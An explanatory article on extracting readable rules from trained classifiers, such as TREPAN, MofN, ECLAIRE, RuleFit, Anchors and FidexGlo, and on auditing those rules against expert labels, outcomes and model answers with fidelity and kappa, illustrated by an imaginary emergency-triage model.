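# Extracting and Auditing Rules from Classifiers Trained on Expert Labels

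## What is checked when a classifier trained by experts is turned into rules?

A classifier is a computer program that takes facts about a case, its inputs, and assigns the case to one of a fixed set of classes. Programmers collect past cases labelled with the right class and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels, rather than writing the sorting procedure by hand. When the labels come from specialists, such as radiologists grading scans or nurses assigning priorities, the trained program in effect imitates their judgement. It often does this well, but in a form nobody can read. A neural network, for example, stores what it has learned as many numerical connection weights. Such a model is called a black box because a person checking it can obtain its answers but cannot find any statement of how it reaches them.

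Rule extraction takes an already trained model and produces statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then this class", which a specialist can read and dispute. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the idea to a routine that S. I. Gallant devised for a simple network at the end of the 1980s. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on a single family of networks. Most of the papers covered methods suited to small networks of the older kind.

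### A triage model with three inputs

Triage is the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Imagine a hospital that trains a network to do it from three inputs: oxygen saturation (how fully the blood is loaded with oxygen, as a clip on the finger measures it), heart rate in beats per minute, and age. The classes are "urgent" and "can wait", and the labels are the triage nurses' own past decisions. An analyst then approximates the network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a class:

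```
Oxygen saturation below 92%?
  yes -> urgent
  no  -> Heart rate above 110?
           no  -> can wait
           yes -> Age 65 or over?
                    yes -> urgent
                    no  -> can wait
```

Each path from the top of the tree to a class is a rule. The longest path to "urgent" gives the rule "if oxygen saturation is 92% or higher, heart rate is above 110, and age is 65 or over, then urgent." A 70-year-old with a saturation of 95% and a heart rate of 120 meets these conditions, but a 40-year-old with the same readings can wait. The tree's four rules form a rule set. Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, write the general form of a rule as $c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_q \Rightarrow T$. The rule assigns a case to class $T$ when all $q$ conditions are true of it. Rules taken from a tree never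 overlap, because each patient follows exactly one path, but some other methods produce sets in which several rules apply to one patient.

A rule's coverage is the share of cases that meet its conditions. If 8 in 100 arrivals are older patients with a fast pulse and normal oxygen, the rule above has a coverage of 8%. A looser form, the m-of-n rule, applies when at least m of its n conditions hold, as in "urgent if at least two of these three are true".

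The analyst fitted the tree to the network's answers, so it is a surrogate, a simpler model built to reproduce another model's answers. Fitting a tree directly to the nurses' labels would have been rule induction. Even if the two trees were identical, the first would be evidence about the network and the second about the nurses' decisions.

### From the patient to the reader

A nurse judges a patient arriving at the hospital, someone records the judgement as a label, a training procedure fits a network to the labels, an extraction procedure turns the network into rules, and a reader interprets the rules. An error can enter at any step, but the reader sees only the rules.

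A triage nurse may act on information the model lacks, such as a patient's pallor or the ambulance crew's account of what happened. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call such information "model unobservables". It shapes the human decision, but the model is trained to predict that decision from only the inputs it has. Some patients are missing from the data entirely. For a triage test built on a Boston hospital's records, *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) excluded people who had gone home without being seen and kept only visits with every triage field filled in. This is ordinary data cleaning, but a model trained on records filtered this way would have no examples of patients who gave up waiting, or whose nurse was too busy to complete the form.

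A recorded label may not match the expert's judgement. A widely used practice dataset labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous based on a field guide. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, point out that the dataset's compiler put mushrooms of "unknown edibility" in the poisonous class and did not record which ones. A rule extracted from a model trained on these labels may therefore call a mushroom poisonous when the expert had said only that its edibility was unknown. Chest X-ray collections raise a similar worry, since software generated many of their labels from radiologists' written reports. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists re-examined 120 images from two such collections. Where they rejected a label of lung cancer, they commonly saw an infection, fluid around the lung, or nothing.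 Software errors may not account for all of these mismatches, because the radiologists also disagreed with each other. In 40 of the 47 cases on which they differed, one agreed with the recorded disease while the other saw no finding or could not make it out.

Training adds its own errors, which an average score can hide. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of plasma cells in bone marrow, which doctors count to diagnose the cancer multiple myeloma. Plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells in a sample, so a classifier can score well on average by classifying the other cells correctly while missing the plasma cells.

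Extraction loses detail by design, because a tree with four rules cannot reproduce everything a network does. The analyst decides how much detail to give up for a short list. Sirocchi and Verda note that rule sets in medicine often run to hundreds of rules, and at that size a specialist can read every line and still not see which combinations of inputs matter. Readers may also accept automated output without scrutiny, a habit called automation bias. Gitau describes it as most dangerous when people are short of time and the system carries authority, as a neatly printed rule probably does to some extent.

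### Expert labels and outcome labels

An expert label is the class that a specialist assigned to a case, while an outcome label is based on what later happened, such as death or discharge. Triage has both kinds of label. In most US emergency departments, a nurse rates each patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index, and *Can LLMs Rank?* treats that rating as the right answer. The tool in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* predicts three outcomes: intensive care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. It then converts the probabilities into the same five levels. Rules extracted from a model of the nurses' ratings would describe when nurses call a patient urgent, while rules extracted from the outcome tool would describe which patients turn out to need intensive care, surgery or admission.

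Expert labels can differ widely from what later proves correct. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared nurses' ratings with the care patients later received, over 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. By that standard, the nurses misjudged 32.2% of visits, rating 28.9% too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. They identified about 66% of critically ill patients. Some of these errors are apparent only in hindsight, because the comparison relies on later treatment that nurses couldn't have known about at triage. Still, if a network copied the nurses perfectly and rules copied the network perfectly, the rules would repeat the nurses' mistakes and score 100% for accuracy against the nurses' ratings.

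Outcome labels can be wrong, just as expert labels can. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) applied the same outcome-based method to 5,929 patients with a brain haemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack, and two of the researchers checked 50 records by hand. They agreed with more than 95% of the "undertriaged" and "correct" labels, but with fewer than half of the "overtriaged" labels. Many of the patients labelled "overtriaged" were true emergencies who had passed through the department too quickly to receive any critical treatment there. Ambulance crews had already diagnosed some of the heart attacks. The researchers dropped the overtriage label as unreliable.

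A more basic problem is that the recorded outcome may not be what the expert was trying to judge. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied hotlines for reports of child abuse. A worker decides whether a child is at risk, while a model predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. Many children at risk are never removed. Outcomes that depend on a home visit exist only for calls that a worker chose to investigate, and the visit may itself reduce the danger. The researchers therefore trained their model on the workers' decisions where these appeared consistent and on outcomes elsewhere. They acknowledge that experts can be consistent because they share an error or a prejudice, and that the data alone cannot rule this out.

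Expert labels also vary in quality. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, rank three sources: nurses' first assessments, which they consider quite prone to mistakes; ratings that three experts agreed on afterwards; and textbook cases with unambiguous answers. The choice of source can change a study's result. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), non-experts graded knee X-rays for arthritis with and without AI help, and the help seemed to benefit them when their grades were compared with the image collection's original labels. When an independent panel of radiologists regraded the images, the benefit turned out to come from 23 images that the panel could not classify, where the AI had nudged people towards the original label. The panel's grades do not show which set of labels is closer to the truth, as acknowledged in the study.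 A classifier that scores 94% against expert labels therefore agrees with a professional consensus 94% of the time. Gitau warns against reading this figure as the share of patients it classifies correctly.

### Rules against labels, model and professional knowledge

An auditor can compare a set of rules with the labels, the model, or what the profession knows. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as the label, and fidelity is the share in which they give the same answer as the model. In a review, a specialist judges whether the rules make sense, which need not produce a number.

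People often confuse accuracy, which is how often the rules match the labels, with fidelity, which is how often they match the model, because the two figures tend to be close. They can differ only because of cases where the model disagrees with the label. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from networks. On one task, recognising a type of control region in DNA, the tree matched the labels in 87.6% of test cases but matched the network in only 85.7%. Zhou showed that this conflict is unavoidable, because wherever the network errs, a rule must either copy the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. He advised ignoring fidelity when the goal is a readable classifier and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. An audit of the network has the second goal, so rules that outperform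 the network deserve suspicion.

Rules can also reach high fidelity without being fitted to the classifier's answers. *J-Miner* (2026) condenses text classifiers built on language models into short scorecards, which matched the classifiers' answers in 88.8% of held-out cases on average over six tasks. A control version, fitted to the tasks' reference labels instead, reached 88.7%. When a classifier is mostly right, any rules that describe the task reasonably well will agree with it most of the time. Fidelity measures only whether the answers match. Faithfulness is a separate property, which concerns whether the rules state the grounds on which the classifier decides.

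In the imaginary hospital, suppose the analyst lets the tree grow and the low-oxygen branch splits again, producing a new rule: if oxygen saturation is below 70%, then can wait. The test data contain 200 patients with such readings. The nurses marked 190 of them "can wait", so the rule's accuracy is 95%. The network gives the same answer for 198, so the rule's fidelity is 99%. Any emergency nurse would reject this rule, because a patient whose true saturation is 65% may be dying. Nearly all such readings in this hospital came from a finger clip that had slipped. The nurses ignored the number because they could see that the patient was comfortable, but the network could use only the recorded number. No score computed from these labels or from the network's answers would have exposed the problem.

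Rules can fit the labels and convince specialists but still misdescribe the model, and this failure is harder to notice than the opposite one. A reviewer who approves such rules has not confirmed that they describe the model. Reviewers can also miss errors in labels that come from their own profession. If most nurses hold a mistaken belief, it will pass into the labels, the network and the rules, and will look like common sense to the nurse who reads them.

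### Auditability

A classifier of this kind is auditable if a specialist can find out what it does, test it, and locate an error. With the finger-clip rule, the specialist finds out what the model does by reading the rule. To test it, they enter an invented patient with a saturation of 65%. The network itself returns "can wait", which confirms that the fault is in the network and not just in the tree. To locate the error, they pull the training records with very low readings and discover the slipped clips. Only then is it clear that more records of the same sort would not help. A printed list of rules helps with little beyond the first step, because the others require access to the model and its training data. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) use the word more broadly, for a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment against legal, ethical and technical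 standards. They also emphasize logs, documentation and traceable data, and they distinguish auditability from explainability, which concerns making decisions understandable to people.

Several groups want such audits, for different reasons. Designers and users want reason to trust a model before they rely on it, and Craven and Shavlik add that a readable model may help scientists find a pattern they had missed. Companies audit their own systems to improve them and protect their reputation, though outsiders seldom find internal audits credible. Journalists and researchers look for unfair treatment, as ProPublica, a news organisation, did when it reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Regulators want proof of compliance. Under the European Union's AI Act, medical decision support is among the high-risk uses that require documentation, logs and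 human oversight. Verma and colleagues observe that the Act prescribes no technique for explaining a model to an auditor. It is therefore unclear whether extracted rules would satisfy an inspector.

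## How are rules extracted from a trained classifier?

An analyst can extract rules from a classifier by running cases through it and fitting rules to its outputs, or by deriving rules from the numbers inside it. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use the field's names for these approaches, "pedagogical" and "decompositional". They count 81 distinct methods for feedforward networks, in which signals run from input to output without looping back. All but three describe the whole network rather than a single decision. Two other approaches matter in practice. A classifier made of many decision trees already contains rules, often thousands of them, so the main task is to discard most of them. Some programs instead generate a rule for one case at a time and then merge the results.

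### Fitting a tree to the model's answers

The simplest method is to fit a decision tree, called a surrogate, to the network's predictions on the training cases. *ReasonX* (2026) does this in only a few lines of code, using a tree of depth three, which applies at most three tests to any case. The method's weakness is that each test splits the cases, leaving fewer for choosing the next one. The last test in a tree grown from 1,000 patients may be based on only 30 of them, which makes it unreliable.

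Craven and Shavlik got round this in 1995 with a program called TREPAN (for "trees parroting networks"). A trained network, unlike a panel of nurses, will label as many invented cases as the analyst cares to make up. TREPAN first has the network label the training cases, and these answers replace the recorded labels even where the network is wrong. The tree begins as a single leaf that gives every case the same class. TREPAN then splits one leaf at a time, always taking the leaf with the highest value of

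$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)).$$

Here reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at leaf $n$, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the leaf's class matches the network's answer. The score is therefore the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf and on which the tree and the network disagree.

Suppose the imaginary hospital supplies 1,000 patients, and TREPAN has already split them by whether oxygen saturation is below 92%:

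| Leaf | Patients | Network answers "urgent" | Leaf's class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen below 92% | 120 | 114 | urgent | 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006 |
| Oxygen 92% or higher | 880 | 110 | can wait | 0.88 × 0.125 = 0.110 |

The tree and the network classify 116 patients differently, so fidelity is 88.4%. The normal-oxygen leaf has by far the higher score, so TREPAN expands it, splitting on "heart rate above 110?". The network classifies 90 of the 200 patients with a fast pulse as urgent, and 20 of the other 680. Both new leaves are still labelled "can wait", because that is the network's majority answer in each, so the tree's fidelity has not changed. But the fast-pulse leaf now contains most of the disagreement, and it scores 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.090, while the slow-pulse leaf scores only 0.020.

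TREPAN therefore expands the fast-pulse leaf next and splits it at age 65. The network classifies 76 of the 80 older patients as urgent, so their leaf changes to "urgent". It classifies 14 of the 120 younger patients as urgent, so their leaf stays at "can wait". The disagreements now total 6 + 20 + 4 + 14 = 44, and fidelity rises to 95.6%. The result is the four-rule triage tree that the hospital's analyst drew.

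The scoring formula ranks disagreements by how common they are, regardless of how much harm they could do. In the example, the six low-oxygen patients whom the network classifies as able to wait are the ones with a slipped finger clip. Their leaf scores only 0.006, so a tree limited to three questions never splits it, and the most dangerous thing the network has learned does not appear in the rules. An auditor who worries about rare, dangerous answers has to look for them separately, for instance by having the network classify invented patients with very low readings.

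Before TREPAN chooses a question, it makes sure it has enough cases, at least 1,000 in the published experiments. If only 200 training patients reached the fast-pulse leaf, it would generate 800 more, all with normal oxygen and a pulse above 110, and have the network label them. It draws each input separately from that input's distribution in the training data, so it can produce implausible patients, such as a newborn with an athlete's resting pulse. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, partly fixed this by re-estimating the distributions at a leaf whenever a statistical test found that the patients there differed from those higher up the tree. He decided against drawing cases evenly from all possible combinations of inputs. He reasoned that a short tree cannot match a network everywhere, so it should match best where real cases are likely to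 fall. This suits describing the network's ordinary behaviour, but it again makes rare faults harder to find.

TREPAN's questions are m-of-n tests. To build one, the program first finds the single condition that best separates the classes by a standard measure. It then tries adding conditions, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. In the triage example, it might start with "heart rate above 110", add "age 65 or over" and raise m to two. The resulting test, "at least 2 of these 2", would replace both expansions above.

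TREPAN stops splitting a leaf when it is very likely that nearly all the leaf's cases belong to one class. It keeps querying the network until there is less than a 0.05 probability that $p_c$, the true share of the most common class, is below 0.95. In the low-oxygen leaf, 114 of 120 patients are in one class, which is exactly 95%, so 120 patients are too few to meet this condition. Craven and Shavlik also limited the tree to 15 questions to keep it readable.

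The program was tested on four tasks, using networks with a single hidden layer (the units between the inputs and the answer) of at most 40 units. Few of the labels resemble a nurse's rating. In the voting task, for example, the class is a Congress member's party, which is a matter of record. The program was compared with C4.5, a standard rule-induction program that grows decision trees.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in C4.5 tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
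|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The trees TREPAN extracted were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though on promoters (the DNA control regions) the difference could be due to chance. TREPAN's advantage in size comes partly from counting each m-of-n question as one, even though it can list several conditions. When Craven and Shavlik counted every condition, TREPAN's trees were larger than C4.5's on three of the four tasks, with 23.8 conditions against 11.2 on promoters. TREPAN's tree was smaller by both measures only on protein coding, where it had 36 conditions against 155.

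These figures are old, and the networks were tiny by present standards. The 94.1% fidelity on heart disease means that the tree and the network classified about one patient in 17 differently.

### Turning weights into conditions

A unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the unit switches on. When the inputs are yes-or-no facts, coded 1 and 0, this can be rewritten exactly as rules. Craven gives a unit with five inputs that switches on when

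$$6x_1 + 4x_2 + 4x_3 + 0x_4 - 4x_5 - 9 > 0.$$

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_5$ is false, the sum is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, which is enough to turn the unit on. The remaining inputs cannot lower the sum, so "if $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$, then on" is a valid rule. Without the condition on $x_5$, the sum could fall to −3, so the rule cannot be any shorter. Two more rules complete the description: "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$", and "$x_1$ and $x_3$ and not $x_5$". The input $x_4$ does not appear in any rule because its weight is zero.

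Checking every combination of inputs is difficult because there are so many. Each input can appear in a rule as true, appear as false, or be absent, which gives $3^n$ possible rules for $n$ inputs. The sign of each weight rules out one option, since an input with a positive weight can't help switch the unit on by being false, and this reduces the count to $2^n$. With 20 inputs, the count falls from about 3.5 billion to about a million. But the promoter network in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) had 228 input units, which is too many to check every combination even after this reduction.

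The valid rules can also be too numerous to read even when a computer can find them. A unit that switches on when any 5 of 10 equal inputs are true needs 252 separate "if all of these" rules. Towell and Shavlik ran a search of this kind with a cap on how many rules it could return, and it still produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters. They noticed that many of these rules were variations on one m-of-n statement, and built a method, MofN, to find such statements directly:

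1. For each unit, group the incoming links whose weights are close together.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Delete the groups that never decide whether the unit switches on.
4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, since averaging and deleting have changed when the units switch on.
5. Write one rule per unit, which applies when the weighted count of true conditions passes the threshold.
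6. Where the arithmetic allows, simplify the weighted count to a plain m-of-n statement.

Their example is a unit with three links of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. With a threshold of 11, one strong link plus all four weak ones is not enough (10.5), but two strong links alone are (12.2). The weak links therefore never change the result, and the unit reduces to the rule "at least 2 of the 3 strong links are active".

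Towell and Shavlik translated textbook rules of molecular biology into an initial network, trained it on examples, and then extracted the revised rules. The network's weights therefore began in neat groups and largely stayed in them. On the training cases, the extracted rules matched the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a gene's message. But where the network's answer was wrong, the rules matched it only 10% and 31% of the time, respectively. These two figures are rough because the network made few errors on cases it had trained on. Even so, such low agreement is a problem for an audit, whose main purpose is to find out where the network goes wrong.

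The method also assumes that every hidden unit is either fully on or fully off and stands for something a person could name. Craven objected that trained networks often have units that are partly on and often spread one idea over many units. A bigger network then yields a longer rule list even if what it has learned is no more complicated.

The number of rules also grows rapidly in deep networks, which have several hidden layers. Two methods designed for these networks, DeepRED and REM-D, work backwards from the answer. They write rules about the last hidden layer, then replace each condition with rules about the layer before it, and so on down to the inputs. If a rule has three conditions and each has ten replacements, one step turns it into 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids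 this multiplication by replacing whole rules instead of single conditions. Its program, ECLAIRE, fits a tree that predicts the network's answer from the activity of one hidden layer. For each rule in that tree, it marks the training cases that satisfy the rule and fits a second tree that predicts the mark from the original inputs. The paths that lead to "satisfied" become rules in the final list. ECLAIRE does this for every hidden layer and combines the predictions of the collected rules by vote.

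ECLAIRE had a large advantage over the plain method of fitting a tree to the network's answers only on an artificial puzzle, and the two methods were much closer on real data. In the puzzle, the class depends on whether exactly one of two numbers is above one half. Neither number is informative alone, so a tree that picks one question at a time has no useful first question. The plain tree matched the network on 53% of cases, about what guessing would give, and ECLAIRE matched it on 91.4%. For a breast-tumour subtype predicted from gene activity, ECLAIRE matched the network on 94.7% of cases with 48 rules, and the plain tree on 93.0% with 22 rules. On a large particle-physics dataset, ECLAIRE reached 94.6% with 1,485 rules, and the plain tree 94.1% with 151. The plain tree did better at recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet, with 60.3% against 55.7%, but both figures are too low for an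 audit.

Across the four real tasks with two classes, using the network's internals to extract rules raised fidelity by at most two percentage points and made the rule lists two to ten times as long. That gain is too small to justify the extra reading. The puzzle shows, however, that a plain tree can miss inputs that matter only in combination.

### Thinning out a forest

Many classifiers for tabular data are ensembles: hundreds of decision trees whose answers the program combines. Each tree is readable, but the whole is not. RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced, treats the ensemble as a quarry of candidate rules. Every node below the top of every tree becomes a yes-or-no variable, equal to 1 for a case that meets all the conditions on the path to that node and 0 otherwise. A hundred full trees of depth three contain 1,400 such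 nodes. RuleFit then fits a weighted sum of these variables, to which it can add the original inputs. *Causal rule ensemble approach for multi-arm data* (2025) sets the model out as a constant plus two sums, one over the rules and one over the inputs. In simplified notation:

$$F(x) = b_0 + \sum_k b_k \, r_k(x) + \sum_j d_j \, \tilde{x}_j$$

Each $r_k$ is a rule, each $\tilde{x}_j$ is a slightly modified input, and the $b$s and $d$s are weights.

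An ordinary regression would use nearly all of the 1,400 candidate rules. RuleFit instead uses the LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A rule has to improve the fit by more than the penalty on its weight, and most rules end with a weight of exactly zero. The analyst sets $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the model on part of the data and checking it on the rest. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data* (2019) recommends a larger $\lambda$ than the one with the lowest error, chosen to give the simplest model that performs about as well as the best.

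The surviving rules look like rules from a tree, but each one contributes to a score instead of deciding the class by itself. Suppose the triage model's score starts at −2.0 and the model classifies a patient as urgent if the total is above zero. It adds 2.6 for oxygen below 92%, 0.8 for a heart rate above 110, and another 1.9 if the heart rate is above 110 and the patient is 65 or over. A 70-year-old with normal oxygen and a heart rate of 120 scores −2.0 + 0.8 + 1.9 = 0.7 and is classified as urgent. A 40-year-old with the same readings scores −2.0 + 0.8 = −1.2 and is not, although the heart-rate rule applies to him and counts towards "urgent". A specialist who judges the rules one by one, as clinicians have done with RuleFit rules, is therefore judging contributions to a sum, not statements of the form "if this, then urgent".

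The LASSO also puts rare rules at a disadvantage. It penalizes variables more heavily when they vary little, and a rule that covers 1% of patients varies little. RuleFit compensates for this in the original inputs by rescaling each to a standard deviation of 0.4, about that of a typical rule. It does not rescale the rules, so one with 1% coverage keeps its standard deviation of about 0.1.

Fokkema (2017), in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, compared a newer version of RuleFit with random forests, a common kind of tree ensemble, on four benchmark datasets. The newer version predicted about as accurately and used fewer variables. But RuleFit usually fits its weights to the labels and uses the forest only to supply candidate rules, so the finished list is little help in understanding a particular forest, such as one already in use at the hospital. An auditor of that forest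 would have to fit the weights to the forest's predictions instead of the labels.

### Rules for one case, and how they are merged

A patient's doctor may not care about the model as a whole and may only want to know why it called this patient urgent. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, answer with a rule that holds the model's answer in place. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the case in question, such that the model nearly always gives the same answer when those conditions stay fixed and everything else varies. For a model $f$, a case $x$ and a rule $A$, the precision is

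$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z|A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right],$$

the share of generated cases $z$ satisfying $A$ that get the same class as $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues require at least 95%. Among the rules that pass, their program looks for the one with the widest coverage.

For the 70-year-old with a pulse of 120 and a saturation of 95%, the search starts from an empty rule and tries adding each of his features in turn. Suppose the network classifies 45% of generated patients as urgent when only the fast pulse is fixed, and 40% when only the age is fixed. With both fixed, it classifies 96% as urgent, and the search can stop with the rule "if heart rate is above 110 and age is 65 or over, then urgent". The matching path in the TREPAN tree also required normal oxygen, but only because the tree split on oxygen first. The anchor shows that the network's answer rarely depends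 on oxygen, if at all. The remaining 4% could easily include an older patient with a fast pulse and a slipped finger clip, whom the network would classify as not urgent.

Checking every possible rule on thousands of generated cases would take too long, so the program uses most of its queries on candidate rules whose precision is still in doubt. It keeps the ten best candidates at each stage, so that one bad early choice does not spoil the result. The final rule has a probabilistic guarantee, $P(\text{prec}(A) \geq \tau) \geq 1 - \delta$, with $\tau$ = 0.95 and $\delta$ = 0.05. This guarantee is weaker than the formal proofs against which other researchers have since checked anchors. It also holds only for cases generated in the same way, which may not resemble new patients. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method has to divide continuous measurements such as heart rate into ranges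 beforehand, and the cut points may be arbitrary.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets, covering incomes, rearrests after prison, and loans. The labels in the last two record outcomes. Average precision on unseen cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% across three kinds of model. Coverage was much lower, between 1.1% and 28.6%, so a typical anchor does not apply to most other cases. For a case near the border between two classes, an anchor may have to fix almost every feature, so that it describes little more than that one case.

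To describe the whole model, the program generates many anchors and picks a few that together cover as many cases as possible. For one model that predicts rearrests, the average anchor covered 4.8% of cases, and ten well-chosen ones covered about half, leaving the rest without a rule. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same case, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user when that happens.

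*Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) describes a pair of programs that together give every training case at least one rule. Fidex writes a rule for one case. It starts with no conditions, tries every available threshold on every input, and adds the one that most increases fidelity among the training cases the rule still covers. It repeats this until the rule matches the model's predictions on all of those cases or it reaches a step limit. FidexGlo runs Fidex once for every training case, sorts the resulting rules by coverage, and selects them from the highest coverage down until every training case is covered. Doubling the number of training cases roughly quadruples the running time.

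Fidex requires the locations of the classifier's thresholds. It can read these directly from the trees in a tree ensemble, but a neural network must have a special first layer that rounds each input to one of a fixed number of steps (50 in the experiments on tabular data), so that any border between classes lies on the edge of a step. Ordinary trained networks lack this layer, so Fidex can't be used in many audits.

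Fidelity on unseen cases was above 99% for three of four small public datasets and mostly above 97% for the fourth, a set of radar readings. The rule lists were short, averaging from 2.4 rules for one model on the divorce data to 28.8 for a random forest on the radar data. The fidelity is excellent, but one convention probably raises it. When rules for different classes apply to the same case, FidexGlo keeps only those that agree with the model, so the rules cannot disagree with it. Someone with only the printed list would not know which rule to follow in these cases.

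### Access, length and guarantees

Fidelity figures from different papers are hard to compare because the tasks and models differ. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies that combine deep learning with rules or other symbols. They found that rule sets and trees are still the most common form of explanation, but researchers evaluate them in very different ways. Recent results vary widely. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reports 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules on one collection of linked scientific papers and 99.9% with 31 rules on another. For a language model that screens text for harm, *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) reports between 71% and 98%, depending on the texts. TREPAN's fidelity ranged from 86% to 96%. In the thirty years since, researchers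 have extended extraction to models that did not exist when TREPAN was designed, but high fidelity is still not routine.

| Method | Access it needs | Length of the rules | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Answers to invented cases; training data | 9 to 12 questions per tree | A statistical test at leaves that stop early; nothing for the whole tree |
| MofN | All weights; retraining of thresholds | One rule per unit before simplification | Nothing after averaging and deleting |
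| ECLAIRE | Activity of every hidden layer; training cases | 30 to 1,485 rules on real data | Nothing |
| RuleFit | The trees; labels or the model's answers | About 25 rules on the radar data | Nothing about the ensemble |
| Anchors | Answers to invented cases | 1 to 5 conditions in a user study, for one case | Probable precision of 95% on generated cases |
| FidexGlo | Thresholds of a suitable model; training cases | 2 to 29 rules on small tables | A rule for every training case |

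The auditor's access often determines which method to use. A company may let an outside auditor submit cases to its model but refuse to share the weights, in which case the auditor can still use TREPAN, the plain tree or Anchors. If the company also withholds the training data, the auditor has to generate patients based on a guess about what realistic ones look like, and both the fidelity of a tree and the precision of an anchor depend on that guess.

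Craven describes older methods, by Gallant and by Thrun, that accept a rule only if it holds for every possible input. They fix the inputs that the rule names, let the others range over every allowed value, and calculate the highest and lowest values that each unit could take. If the network's answer stays the same across the whole range, the rule is proved. But the calculation treats the hidden units as if they varied independently, which they seldom do, so it rejects some true rules and returns others with more conditions than they need. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) instead builds networks from units that correspond to logical formulas, so that under the right conditions the formula describes the network exactly. An auditor who receives an ordinary network that has already been trained can't use this approach.

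Merging rules can also remove a guarantee that held for each rule separately. The method for linked scientific papers starts from explanations that are provably sufficient for the individual case, but its merged rules have no such guarantee. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a rule set consistent if some network could obey all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules never leave more than one possible answer for an input. A set can meet both conditions and still describe a different network from the one under audit.

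## How is agreement between rules and model measured?

Most extraction methods guarantee nothing about the finished rules as a whole, so an analyst has to measure how well the rules match the model. The usual measure is fidelity. For a model $M$, a set of rules $R$ and $N$ cases,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[R(x_i) = M(x_i)],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 when the two answers are the same and 0 when they differ. Labels do not appear in the formula, so the calculation is the same whether the model learned from expert labels or outcome labels.

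Researchers also use "fidelity" for other quantities. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 papers that compare a surrogate's outputs with its model's using various measures. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), fidelity is the surrogate's average error, so lower is better, whereas higher is better under the formula above.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 patients for a rare condition and flags 50 of them. If the rules extracted from it never flag anyone, they still match the classifier on the other 950 patients. Their fidelity is therefore 95%, although they contain nothing about what leads the classifier to flag a patient.

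Kappa corrects for this kind of empty agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, or fidelity, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the rules flagged the same number of patients at random. For the rules that flag nobody, $P_e$ = 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. That equals $P_o$, so kappa is 0.

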